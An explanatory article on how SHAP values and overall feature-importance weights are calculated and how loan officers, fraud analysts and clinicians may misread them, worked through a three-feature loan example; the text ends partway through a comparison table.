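# SHAP values and variable-importance weights as explanations for non-specialist decision makers

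## What does a decision maker see when a prediction is explained by feature weights?

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a card payment is fraudulent. Computers usually learn these models from records of past cases. The staff who act on the estimates seldom built the model themselves. To help them, some organisations list the model's inputs, each with a number meant to show how much it counted. These numbers are usually SHAP values or importance weights.

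A feature is a recorded input to the model, such as an applicant's age or the number of payments missed. The score is the number the model produces from the features. It may be a probability, such as a 40% chance that a borrower will default (fail to repay), or points on a scale. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, sells a score that generally runs from 300 to 850, where a higher number means a safer borrower.

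To turn a model's score into a decision, an organisation needs a threshold, a value of the score at which it starts to act differently. The bank in the loan scenario of *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, grants credit when the risk score is below 0.5 and refuses it otherwise. Real lenders set their own thresholds as a matter of policy. FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* gives the example of one lender that keeps its lowest interest rates for people with scores above 730 and another that keeps them for people above 760. A borrower with a score of 745 would qualify for the lowest rates only at the first lender.

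Such models are now common in finance. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a European Banking Authority figure that about 54% of European banks were using AI to assess creditworthiness in November 2024. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England report published that month, found that three quarters of the 118 financial firms surveyed were using AI. Their most common model was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, often a hundred or more. Nobody can tell why one person scored badly by reading through such a model. Yet firms fully automated the decision in only 2% of uses, so staff presumably play some part in many of the others. Among the firms using AI, 81% had some method of explaining their models, most often feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%).

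### An applicant and three bars

Take an applicant for a personal loan who has missed payments in the past, carries a lot of debt and has recently opened a new account. The bank's model puts her chance of default at 40%. For a typical approved applicant the figure is 10%. The bank's threshold lies somewhere between the two, so under its ordinary policy she would not get the loan, but a loan officer can look at the file and decide otherwise. Beneath the score, the officer sees three bars:

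- missed payments: +16
- high debt: +10
- new account: +4

The numbers are percentage points, and they add up to 30, the gap between 10% and 40%. An averaging procedure determines how those 30 points are divided among the three features. The 10% is the reference, the figure from which the software starts when it measures this applicant. An officer who does not know the reference cannot tell what the +16 is measured against.

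The bars are useful to the officer partly because the officer may have information that is not among the features. If the missed payments turn out to be another lender's clerical error, the bars show that the largest part of the applicant's extra risk comes from that error, which the 40% alone would not reveal. The officer may also have to answer for the decision. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap*, a paper on a prototype for private lenders, points out that people who may be held accountable for acting on a prediction can have several follow-up questions before they feel able to rely on it. They may distrust the system, hold a different view of the case, or want to learn something about borrowers in general.

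These wants are modest and practical, and they differ somewhat from what SHAP's designers had in mind. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, gives three reasons for caring about interpretation: it helps users trust the model appropriately, shows how the model could be improved, and helps people understand the process being modelled. A loan officer shares the first concern, but improving the model is the data scientist's job, and understanding the process is closer to research than to deciding on loan applications.

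### One case or many

The three bars are a local explanation, which means they explain the score for one case. Another applicant scored by the same model would get different bars.

An importance weight is a single number for how much a model relies on a feature across many cases. FICO publishes well-known weights for groups of features in its own score: about 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. These weights don't describe any particular person. Someone who has never missed a payment and someone who has missed six will both see payment history listed at 35%, though it helps the first person's score and hurts the second's. FICO also cautions that the importance of any piece of information depends on everything else in the credit report. For example, a new account can matter more for someone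 who has only a few accounts.

So the loan officer could not have worked out the applicant's bars from a table of importance weights, and quoting the table to the applicant as the reason for her score would be a mistake. The mistake is easy to make because "feature importance" is used in two senses. In the Bank of England's survey, it means a general ranking of features, and SHAP is a separate item. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) use the term for weights attached to a single prediction, and count SHAP among them. Anyone who gets a chart labelled "feature importance" has to ask whether it is about this case or about the model in general.

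Local explanations can also be combined into more global ones. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations, and one company that explained credit models for financial institutions was planning to average its local explanations over everybody with the same outcome. That would support statements such as "among people refused a loan, age mattered most on average", which can help a risk analyst understand the model but don't explain why any one person was refused.

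### Bars, waterfalls, lists and sentences

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) modelled the display in their fraud-review study on professional risk tools. The reviewer sees a risk score between 0 and 1, its rank among all the cases, and a horizontal bar chart of the four features that raise or lower the score most. The screen also shows a few short phrases generated from the same numbers and a panel with the raw data. Showing only four features is sensible on a crowded screen, though it leaves out the other contributions. The loan applicant's three bars account for the whole 30-point gap, but when the screen shows four of a model's fifty features, the bars will generally not add up to the gap, and the reviewer cannot tell from them how much is missing.

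A waterfall chart lays the bars end to end so that the reader can see how they add up. The reader starts at the bottom, at the reference, and each row moves the running total up or down until it reaches the score. For the applicant, with the smallest step first, the total would go from 10% to 14% with the new account, to 24% with the debt and to 40% with the missed payments. In the example in SHAP's documentation for its *waterfall plot*, red bars show features that push the output up and blue bars show those that push it down. By default the chart has at most ten rows, with the smallest contributions merged into one. For a common type of classifier, the default scale is log-odds, a logarithmic measure of chance, on which the applicant's gap would appear as about 1.8 rather than 30 percentage points.

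Colours don't mean the same thing in every display. In the documentation's example, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, so red marks features that make a high income more likely. Chromik's prototype for lenders is laid out like a spreadsheet, with one row per loan request, and uses red cells to mark values that raise the risk of default and green cells to mark values that lower it. A loan officer used to the prototype could easily misread red in the documentation's example as a bad sign.

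The beeswarm plot is the usual way to show SHAP values for many cases at once, with one dot per feature for each case. Sheh (2026), in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk to American insurance regulators, likens it to a bunch of waterfall plots with their zeros lined up. It suits someone reviewing a model better than someone handling a single case.

A ranked list shows the order of the features but not how much each one contributed. American consumers see such lists in the "score factors" that FICO provides with a credit score. The applicant's list would read "missed payments, high debt, new account," and she could not tell from it that missed payments contributed four times as much as the new account.

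The shortest form of explanation is a sentence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gave reviewers phrases like "Age value of 70 is high", which software wrote from the SHAP values by fixed rules. The credit-model company in the interviews of Bhatt and colleagues turned contributions into shares, in statements like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The applicant's missed payments make up 16 of 30 points, so her sentence would read "53% of the decision was decided by your missed payments". A second applicant with a score of 13%, the same 10% reference, and bars of +1.6, +1.0 and +0.4 would have the same shares and get the same sentence. Yet this person is barely riskier than the typical approved applicant and may well get the loan. The sentence omits both the score and the reference, and it refers to the decision instead of the score.

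### The readers and their questions

People who use these displays at work want to know whether to trust the score, what to check, what to tell the person affected, and what to change. Which of these matter to them, and how much, depends on the job.

Fraud analysts have limited time for each alert. In the tool that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues built, the reviewer had to answer "risk" or "no risk" and move on to the next case, so the explanation's main purpose is to help the analyst decide whether to trust the score and what to check. If the longest bar belongs to an odd-looking value, the analyst can check it in the panel of raw data. Sheh distinguishes between calibrating trust and raising it. An explanation works as intended when an analyst follows the longest bar to a faulty record and trusts the score less as a result.

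At the institutions served by the credit-model company, the same bar chart has to serve staff with different jobs. Risk analysts review the explanations before launch to check whether the model uses the features a person would use for the same task. Loan officers review individual outputs and decide whether to override them. Customer-support staff can use the explanations to answer questions about what went into a loan decision. Bhatt and colleagues also list insurance risk analysts and content moderators among the people who receive such explanations.

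Clinicians often most need to know what to change. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, describe a system that warns of low blood oxygen in the next five minutes. In their example, the patient's odds are 2.4 times the normal level. The display breaks that figure into factors that multiply: 0.75 for a normal pulse, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the air moved with each breath), 1.9 for a high body mass index and 1.2 for everything else. The anaesthetist can't change the patient's weight during the operation but can adjust the breathing. The team estimated that about 20% of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings under the anaesthetist's control. Most clinicians have not yet seen such a display in their own work, however. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence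 in anesthesiology prediction models*, find that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in anaesthesiology research, but that the models are still largely unused at the bedside.

There is even less evidence on plant operators. Bhatt and colleagues mention factory workers analysing inefficiencies in a production line as one use of explanations, but none of the deployments in their table is in a factory. An operator presumably needs to know much the same things as the anaesthetist, namely which reading to inspect and which setting to change.

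A list of weights may not be the right answer to all of these questions. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) listed questions that users might ask about an AI system and used the list in interviews with 20 design practitioners to find where the available methods fell short of what products needed. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) takes a credit-approval case and gives each party a different explanation. The data scientist gets rules. The customer gets the factors that sufficed for the result and the ones that would have reversed it. The loan officer gets typical examples of approved customers, with no bars. That is a reasonable choice for an officer who mainly wants to know whether the lender has lent to similar people before, because the officer can't learn that from the applicant's +16, +10 and +4.

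### From game theory to the loan desk

The idea behind the bars dates from 1953, when the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, in *A Value for n-Person Games*, proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members according to what each adds. Several researchers later treated features as the members and a model's output as the earnings. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods, three of them already built on Shapley's equations, had the same additive form, and they proposed SHAP values as the common measure. They also released software, and its charts are what most people now picture when they speak of SHAP.

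Those charts were developed among programmers. The documentation for the waterfall plot is a code notebook in which the reader loads a dataset, trains a model and draws the chart in a few lines. When a bar looks strange, the notebook suggests drawing another kind of chart and examining the data. Chromik argues that such displays leave the interpretation entirely to the user and so mostly suit developers and data scientists. Interviews by Bhatt and colleagues fit this view, at least for the years just after SHAP appeared. Engineers were by far the most common readers of local explanations, and they used them to check models before release. A developer who is puzzled by the applicant's +10 for debt can lower the debt figure and run the model again, whereas the loan officer usually has only the chart.

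An early exception came from the same laboratory. Lundberg and colleagues included anaesthetists on the team that designed their operating-room display, and tested it with five practising anaesthetists. The model used 3,905 features at each moment of an operation. The display combined them into groups a clinician would recognise, named only the largest groups, and showed the risk as a multiple of the normal level.

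## How is a SHAP value calculated, and what does the number say?

The loan applicant's bars of +16, +10 and +4 come from eight scores. Two are the 10% for the typical approved applicant and the 40% for the applicant herself. The software gets the other six by scoring made-up people who share some of her values and otherwise match the typical applicant. For example, someone with her missed payments, but not her high debt or new account, scores 20%.

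| Features with the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| M | 20% |
| D | 14% |
| N | 14% |
| M and D | 36% |
| M and N | 24% |
| D and N | 18% |
| M, D and N | 40% |

The value function defines what the model's output is taken to be when only some features are known. In this example, an unknown feature takes the typical approved applicant's value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. If the reference is a group instead of a single case, the software can repeat the calculation for each member and average the results, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows.

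### Six orders

The calculation starts with the typical approved applicant and switches each feature, one at a time, to the value for the applicant being explained. If the missed payments are switched first, the score rises from 10% to 20%, so they add 10 points. If the debt is switched first, the score rises to 14%, and the missed payments then raise it to 36%, so they add 22 points. The model doesn't specify an order, so Shapley's rule averages a feature's contribution over every possible order.

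| Order | M adds | D adds | N adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, N | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| M, N, D | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| D, M, N | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| D, N, M | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| N, M, D | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| N, D, M | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 16 | 10 | 4 |

Every row adds up to 30 because every order starts at 10% and ends at 40%, so the averages also add up to 30. Missed payments add 10 points when they come before the debt and 22 when they come after it. The bar on the officer's screen shows the midpoint, 16, although missed payments don't add 16 points in any single order.

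### The formula

Ten features have more than 3.6 million orders, and many of those orders repeat the same comparison. The usual formula groups the repeats together:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ (phi) is the SHAP value of feature i.
- d is the number of features, here three.
- S is a group of features that does not include i. It may be empty. |S| is the number of features in it.
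- v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the score when i has joined them. The difference is what i adds to that group.
- The exclamation mark means "multiply by every smaller whole number down to 1", so 3! is 6. By convention 0! is 1.
- Σ means "add up the results for every possible S".

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features that come before it and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after it, out of d! orders in all. For missed payments, S can be empty (two orders out of six), debt alone (one), the new account alone (one), or both (two):

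2/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 22 + 1/6 × 10 + 2/6 × 22 = 16

### Four axioms and what follows from them

Rules other than averaging over orders might also sound fair. The main argument for averaging is that it is the only rule that meets all four of a set of conditions called axioms.

Efficiency requires the contributions to add up to the whole gap, as 16 + 10 + 4 = 40 − 10 does. Symmetry requires two features to get the same value if they add the same amount to every group of features that contains neither. Debt and the new account each add 4 points to the typical applicant's score, but once the missed payments are included, debt adds 16 and the new account still adds 4, so their bars can differ. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the score. If the bank also recorded the make of the applicant's phone and it never affected the score, the phone's bar would be zero. Additivity requires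 that when a score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's SHAP value for the total equals the sum of its SHAP values for the two parts.

Additivity does much to determine the SHAP values. The applicant's 30 points can be written as a sum of two parts. In the first, missed payments add 10, debt adds 4 and the new account adds 4, whatever the other features are. The second is worth 12 points, which only a person with both missed payments and high debt gets. Together they reproduce the table of scores. For example, the score for M and D is 10 + 10 + 4 + 12 = 36.

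In the simple part, the axioms require each feature to get what it adds, namely 10, 4 and 4. In the 12-point part, the new account is a dummy and gets nothing, while missed payments and debt are interchangeable and so must get 6 each. Adding the parts gives 16, 10 and 4, without any averaging over orders. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sketches a general proof that works in much the same way. It breaks any value function into pieces that contribute only when every member of a certain group is present, and the axioms determine how each piece is divided.

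Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question whether additivity should be one of the axioms. They see no clear meaning in the sum of two games and cite a game-theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, one could give zero to features that never affect the output and equal shares to all the others. The applicant's bars would then be +10, +10 and +10, and the officer could not tell which feature mattered most, so additivity seems worth having here. Kumar and colleagues worry that SHAP values can be just as uninformative when features interact strongly. If a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent and average zero, every feature gets the same SHAP value even if one is far larger than the others.

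Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a different set of conditions. They kept efficiency under the name "local accuracy", added a condition that missing features get a value of zero, and replaced additivity with consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group as before, the feature's value must not fall. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show why consistency matters using two small models of disease risk. In the first, patients with both a fever and a cough have a risk of 80 and everyone else has a risk of 0. The second is the same except that it adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough. The second model therefore relies more on the cough, and for a patient with both symptoms the cough's SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. Under an older method for decision trees, which follows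 only the order in which the tree splits on the features, the cough's contribution for the same patient falls from 40 to 25.

Lundberg and Lee also wrongly claimed that symmetry follows from their other conditions and can be left out. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gave another, along with a full proof that the result holds once symmetry is restored as a condition. In the loan example, someone who always used the order M, D, N would get bars of +10, +16 and +4, which make debt's bar the largest and still satisfy Lundberg and Lee's three conditions. The error doesn't affect the SHAP formula, which does satisfy symmetry.

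### What the theorem leaves open

The uniqueness theorem applies once the eight scores are fixed. For those scores, 16, 10 and 4 are the only bars that satisfy the axioms. But most models cannot run with the debt value missing, so somebody first has to choose a value function to produce the scores, and the axioms don't determine which one to use.

A bank could, for example, replace the typical applicant's values with averages over real people. When only the missed payments are known, the score would be the average for all past applicants who had missed payments. This is called the conditional value function. Suppose half of those people also had high debt, few people with high debt had missed payments, and the other averages stay the same. The score for M alone then becomes 28, halfway between 20 and 36, and the score for M and N becomes 32, halfway between 24 and 40. The formula now gives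 +20 for missed payments, +6 for debt and +4 for the new account.

The model and the applicant are the same as before, and both sets of bars meet all four axioms. The bar for missed payments has grown and the bar for debt has shrunk because, under the new rule, learning about the missed payments also makes high debt more likely.

The conditional rule can even produce a bar for a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, and the finished model ignored seven of them. Baseline Shapley gave those seven a value of zero, but the conditional version did not. This is consistent with the dummy axiom because the axiom applies to the value function, not to the model's formula. The average over people can change when an unused feature becomes known. Under this rule, an officer would be wrong to assume that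 every bar belongs to a feature the model uses.

Using the typical applicant's values avoids this problem but can create another. Such methods score invented combinations of values, some of which may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output for them may mean little. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22.

Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That seems a little strong, since the theorem does rule out every other division once the scores are fixed. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer the bars +16, +10, +4 to the bars +20, +6, +4. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that all of them rest on assumptions and that the value function is often the choice that matters most in Shapley-based ones. They want anyone who reports the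 values to report the assumptions too.

### 22 points, not 16

Replacing only the missed payments with the typical applicant's value lowers the applicant's score by 22 points, to 18%, as the row for D and N in the table of scores shows. The most common misreading of "+16" is that this change would lower the score by 16 points, to 24%.

The difference can affect the decision. Suppose the missed payments turn out to be another lender's clerical error, and the bank refuses loans to anyone who scores above 20%. An officer who subtracts the missed-payments bar from the score will think the corrected application still fails, when it actually passes. The other bars also change. With the error corrected, debt and the new account get +4 each, so the bar for debt shrinks from 10 to 4 even though the applicant owes the same amount.

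The same exercise for the other two features gives a drop of 16 points for debt (from 40% to 24%) and 4 for the new account (from 40% to 36%). The three drops add up to 42, which is more than the 30 points to be explained.

In their lecture slides *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use an extreme case to show why such drops can't serve as shares. Suppose a team earns 1 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise. Losing any one member lowers the team's earnings by 1, but the team doesn't have enough money to pay every member 1. Shapley's rule divides the 1 equally among them.

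Kumar and colleagues raise this point on behalf of people who want to know how to get a better result. The effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions in the average. In the formula for missed payments, it is the last term, the 22 with a weight of 2/6. The new account adds 4 points in every order, so removing it takes away 4, the same as its SHAP value. The chart doesn't show that the +4 can be read this way but the +16 can't.

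### Splitting a joint effect

Missed payments and debt interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other. Alone, they add 10 and 4 points to the typical applicant's score. Together they add 26, which is 12 more than the sum. This extra is the 12-point part from the earlier derivation. It disappears when either feature is removed, so the drops count it twice and total 42 instead of 30. Adding each feature alone to the typical applicant's score leaves it out, so those increases total only 18.

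SHAP values count the joint effect once, with half going to each feature. Lundberg and colleagues (2018) also propose SHAP interaction values, which show the joint effect separately. To calculate it for a pair of features, take the score with both, subtract the two scores with only one, and add the score with neither: 36 − 20 − 14 + 10 = 12. The result is also 12 if the new account is present throughout (40 − 24 − 18 + 14). The method averages over such cases and divides the result equally between the two features.

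| | M | D | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own effect | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of the joint effect | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| SHAP value | 16 | 10 | 4 |

A standard chart shows only the last row. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) notes that each local explanation loses the distinction between a feature's own effect and its joint effects. This applicant would get the same three bars from a different model in which missed payments always add 16 points, debt always adds 10 and a new account always adds 4. Under that model, correcting the missed payments really would bring her down to 24%.

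A little evidence suggests that people find an equal split natural. Lundberg and colleagues recruited 34 people online, without selecting them for knowledge of machine learning, and showed them the first of the two disease models. They told participants that a fever and a cough had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80 and asked them to divide the 60 points as they saw best. The most common answer was an equal split. But the two symptoms play identical roles in that model, so most people probably had little reason to choose anything else. The study doesn't cover a case like the applicant's, where one feature has a larger effect on its own than the other does.

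One could also object to giving every order the same weight. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to use only orders that place causes before their effects. If the applicant's debt led to her missed payments, only the three orders with D ahead of M would count. Missed payments would get +22, debt +4 and the new account +4, so the whole joint effect would go to the missed payments. The equal split is a reasonable default when nobody knows which came first, but it's a convention rather than a finding about the applicant.

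### Too many subsets

In general, the exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the features. Each feature is either in the subset or out of it, so d features have 2^d subsets. Three features have 8, ten have 1,024, and twenty have about a million. With fifty features, a computer that produced a million scores a second would need roughly 36 years to calculate one applicant's SHAP values.

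The simplest shortcut is to sample. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) describes a procedure that draws a random order, takes the features that come before the one of interest, records how much the score changes when that feature joins them, and repeats. The estimate is the average of these changes. For the applicant's missed payments, each draw gives either 10 or 22 with equal probability, so an estimate from a single draw is always off by 6 points. With three random orders, there is still a one-in-eight chance that missed payments come before debt every time. The officer would then see bars of +10 for missed payments and +16 for debt, with the wrong feature at the top.

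Drawing more orders makes the estimate more precise, but slowly. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95% margin of error for a sampled SHAP value as 1.96 times the standard deviation of the draws, divided by the square root of the number of draws. The standard deviation for missed payments is 6 points, so nine draws give a margin of about 4 points either way, and 36 draws give a margin of about 2. No one would sample with only three features, but the same arithmetic applies to models with fifty.

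KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced and which works with any model, goes about it differently. It samples subsets, gets a score for each, and then fits one number per feature, so that the reference score plus the numbers for the features in a subset comes as close as possible to the model's score for that subset. This is a linear regression with two constraints: the fit has to be exact for the empty subset and for the full one. Each subset S in between gets the weight

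(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one feature has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. If the regression uses every subset, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values, a result that Lundberg and Lee stated and for which van Batenburg has supplied a complete proof.

With three features, all six in-between subsets have equal weight in the fit. For missed payments alone, the bars give 10 + 16 = 26%, but the model gives 20%. For debt and the new account together, the bars give 24% and the model gives 18%. The bars are 6 points too high for four of the six subsets and correct for the other two. No other three numbers that add up to 30 fit better overall. So the SHAP values are the best approximation of this model as a simple sum, but the model isn't a simple sum. The officer who expected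 24% after the clerical correction was relying on that approximation for a subset where it is 6 points too high.

KernelSHAP's estimates vary from run to run because it draws the subsets at random. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) ran it 250 times on one prediction from census data and found that nearly all of the error was random variation rather than systematic bias. They also noted that the original method provided no estimate of this error and no guidance on how many samples to take. Their version calculates 95% intervals and can stop when the estimates have settled. Sampling each subset together with its complement (M with D and N, for instance) also made the method about nine times faster on average. *Shapley Values* (2025) has since proved their conjecture that halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

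TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids sampling but works only for models made of decision trees, such as the gradient-boosting models common in finance. It goes down each tree once, rather than once per subset, and tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each branch. It then adds up the results from all the trees, which additivity permits. For a model with 100 features and trees ten levels deep, this reduces a factor of 2^100 in the running time to a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues reported explaining a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

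TreeSHAP's results are exact, but only for the value function it uses, and different versions use different ones. One version is conditional and the other is interventional, meaning that it fills in unknown features from reference data without regard to the known ones. Kumar and colleagues, who list both versions, also note that KernelSHAP estimates the interventional kind in practice, although Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages. Two programs can therefore give the applicant different bars even when both calculate correctly.

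Some systems need SHAP values faster than either method can compute them. For their fraud-review study, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a second model to predict the values in one step, fast enough for a live payment system. The predictions were close to the values from a long KernelSHAP run, but even for the value function with the best match, the two methods ranked the same feature first in only about 90% of cases.

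Uncertainty can also come from the data used to compute the value function. In a housing example in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), a sample of 0.4% of the data was too small to determine which of the top two features mattered more for one case, but a 6.4% sample was enough. Drawing more feature subsets would not have helped, because the uncertainty was about the population the data came from.

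Displays rarely show the sampling error in SHAP values. A waterfall chart prints one number on each bar, with no margin of error. Adding up the bars doesn't reveal the error either, because KernelSHAP forces them to sum to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, however few subsets it has sampled. If that gap is 30, inaccurate bars of +10, +16 and +4 still add up to it.

The three features can be changed one at a time, in six possible orders, from the typical approved applicant's values to this applicant's. Her "+16" means that, averaged over those orders, changing missed payments raises the model's predicted chance of default by 16 percentage points.

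## What do overall importance weights measure, and what do they leave out about a single case?

The +16 for missed payments describes one applicant. A bank that wants to know how much its model relies on missed payments in general needs an importance weight. Data scientists calculate these weights in several ways, which can rank the same features differently. Some weights measure how far a feature moves the model's output, while others measure how much it improves the model's accuracy.

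### Coefficients

The oldest importance weights come from linear regression. The model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the coefficient, and adds up the results. Suppose a simple model adds 3 percentage points of risk for each missed payment and 0.5 points for each $1,000 of debt. Missed payments seem to matter six times as much. But if the bank records debt in units of $10,000, the coefficient for debt becomes 5 and debt seems to matter more, even though no applicant's score changes.

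A standardised coefficient solves this problem. It is the raw coefficient multiplied by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies from person to person. If the standard deviations are 2 missed payments and $6,000 of debt, the standardised coefficients are 6 and 3 points. These can be compared, but they depend on the bank's customers as well as its model. At a lender whose customers all owe similar amounts, the same model would have a much smaller standardised coefficient for debt.

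Of the common importance weights, only coefficients have a sign, which shows the reader whether a feature raises or lowers the score. However, many lenders use boosted trees, which have no coefficients.

### Credit for splits

A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment. Impurity importance, or Gini importance, measures how well the questions about each feature separate the borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. The Gini impurity of a group is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share who defaulted. It is 0 if everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 if half defaulted.

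In an example group of 100 past borrowers, 20 defaulted, so the group's impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Of the 100, 20 had missed payments, and 12 of those defaulted (impurity 0.48). Of the other 80, 8 defaulted (impurity 0.18). The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.24. The credit for the question about missed payments is the reduction, 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08. The software adds up each variable's credits over all the trees and usually rescales the totals so that the weights sum to 1.

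These credits come from the data the trees learned from, so a feature can receive credit for helping the model memorise chance patterns in those data. Features with many distinct values have an advantage because they offer more places to split.

### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance works with any kind of model. The analyst takes cases with known outcomes and shuffles one column, such as the number of missed payments, so that each person gets someone else's value. The other columns stay the same. The same trained model then scores the altered cases. If its accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, missed payments have a permutation importance of 6 percentage points.

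On 1,000 past applicants, that means 60 more mistakes than before. The figure doesn't show which applicants were affected. It is also a net figure, since the model will by luck get a few people right whom it had got wrong before. Nobody can calculate it for the applicant with the 40% score, because nobody yet knows whether she will repay.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a related measure, model reliance, as the error after scrambling divided by the error before. Here the error rises from 10% to 16%, so the model reliance is 1.6. A value of 1 means scrambling doesn't change the error, and 2 means the error doubles. The ratio can give a different impression from the difference. A model whose accuracy falls from 98% to 92% also loses 6 points, but its error quadruples. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model has a relationship backwards,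 because scrambled values then cause less error than real ones.

The result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance. Fisher and colleagues avoid this by averaging over every possible pairing of one person's missed payments with another person's remaining data.

Even for a linear regression, this kind of weight differs from a coefficient. In the simplest case, where the model has the average outcome right, scrambling a feature raises the average squared error by twice the square of its standardised coefficient. If the coefficients are 6 for missed payments and 3 for debt, the error rises by 72 and 18, so missed payments are twice as important as debt by coefficient but four times as important by this weight. Squaring also removes the sign, so the weight doesn't show whether a higher value of the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

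### Two columns with the same information

Suppose the bank also records how many late-payment letters each borrower received, which nearly always matches the number of missed payments. A model with many trees will use missed payments in some trees and letters in others. When the analyst shuffles only the missed payments, the trees that use letters still make reasonable predictions, so accuracy falls by perhaps 1 point. Shuffling only the letters also lowers accuracy by about 1 point. Each column therefore looks unimportant, even though shuffling both at once would lower accuracy by about 6 points.

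This happens with real data. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, a worked example from a widely used software library, trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to diagnose breast cancer. The model is 97% accurate on new cases, yet shuffling any one column of the training data lowers accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Taken at face value, these small drops would mean that none of the columns matters much to the model.

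The example addresses this by grouping the correlated columns, keeping one from each group and training a new forest, which is also 97% accurate. The new weights are easier to interpret, but they describe the new model. An auditor who has to report on the original would do better to shuffle each group of related columns together.

Impurity importance has a milder version of the problem. The forest chooses each split from a random subset of features, so correlated features share the credit. The scikit-learn documentation describes the impurity weights in this example as fairly trustworthy, partly because the features all have many distinct values. A bank's data, which mixes yes-or-no fields with exact balances, wouldn't meet that condition.

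When two variables are nearly identical, some models rely on only one of them. Missed payments might then have an importance of 6 and the letters 0, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the letters carry no information about default.

Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among people who match on all the others. This measures what the feature adds beyond the other features, which is almost nothing if it nearly copies one of them. It also avoids creating impossible combinations, such as six missed payments and no letters. However, it is difficult to find enough people who match on everything else.

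A standard permutation chart shows none of this, and it is easy to make. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that requires no programming. All 20 participants, half of them new to machine learning, generated and analysed a permutation chart.

### Averaging SHAP values

The mean absolute SHAP value is the average size of a feature's SHAP values, ignoring their signs. If missed payments add 16 points to one applicant's score and a clean record takes 4 off another's, the mean absolute value for the two is 10. If the signs were kept, the average would be 6, because the contributions would partly cancel.

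The mean absolute SHAP value measures how much a feature moves the model's output, whether or not the output is right. Imagine a model that adds or subtracts 5 points according to the make of the applicant's phone, which has nothing to do with repayment. The phone's mean absolute SHAP value is 5. Its permutation importance is about zero, because shuffling phone makes among applicants barely changes the model's accuracy. Someone who saw only the permutation chart would think the model ignored phones, although they move every score by 5 points.

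| Weight | What it measures | Unit | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | Change in output per unit of the feature | Output units per feature unit | Yes |
| Standardised coefficient | Change in output per standard deviation of the feature | Output units | Yes |
| Impurity importance | How well the feature's splits separate outcomes in the training data | Impurity, usually rescaled to total 1 | No |
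| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling | Points of accuracy, or another measure of error | No |
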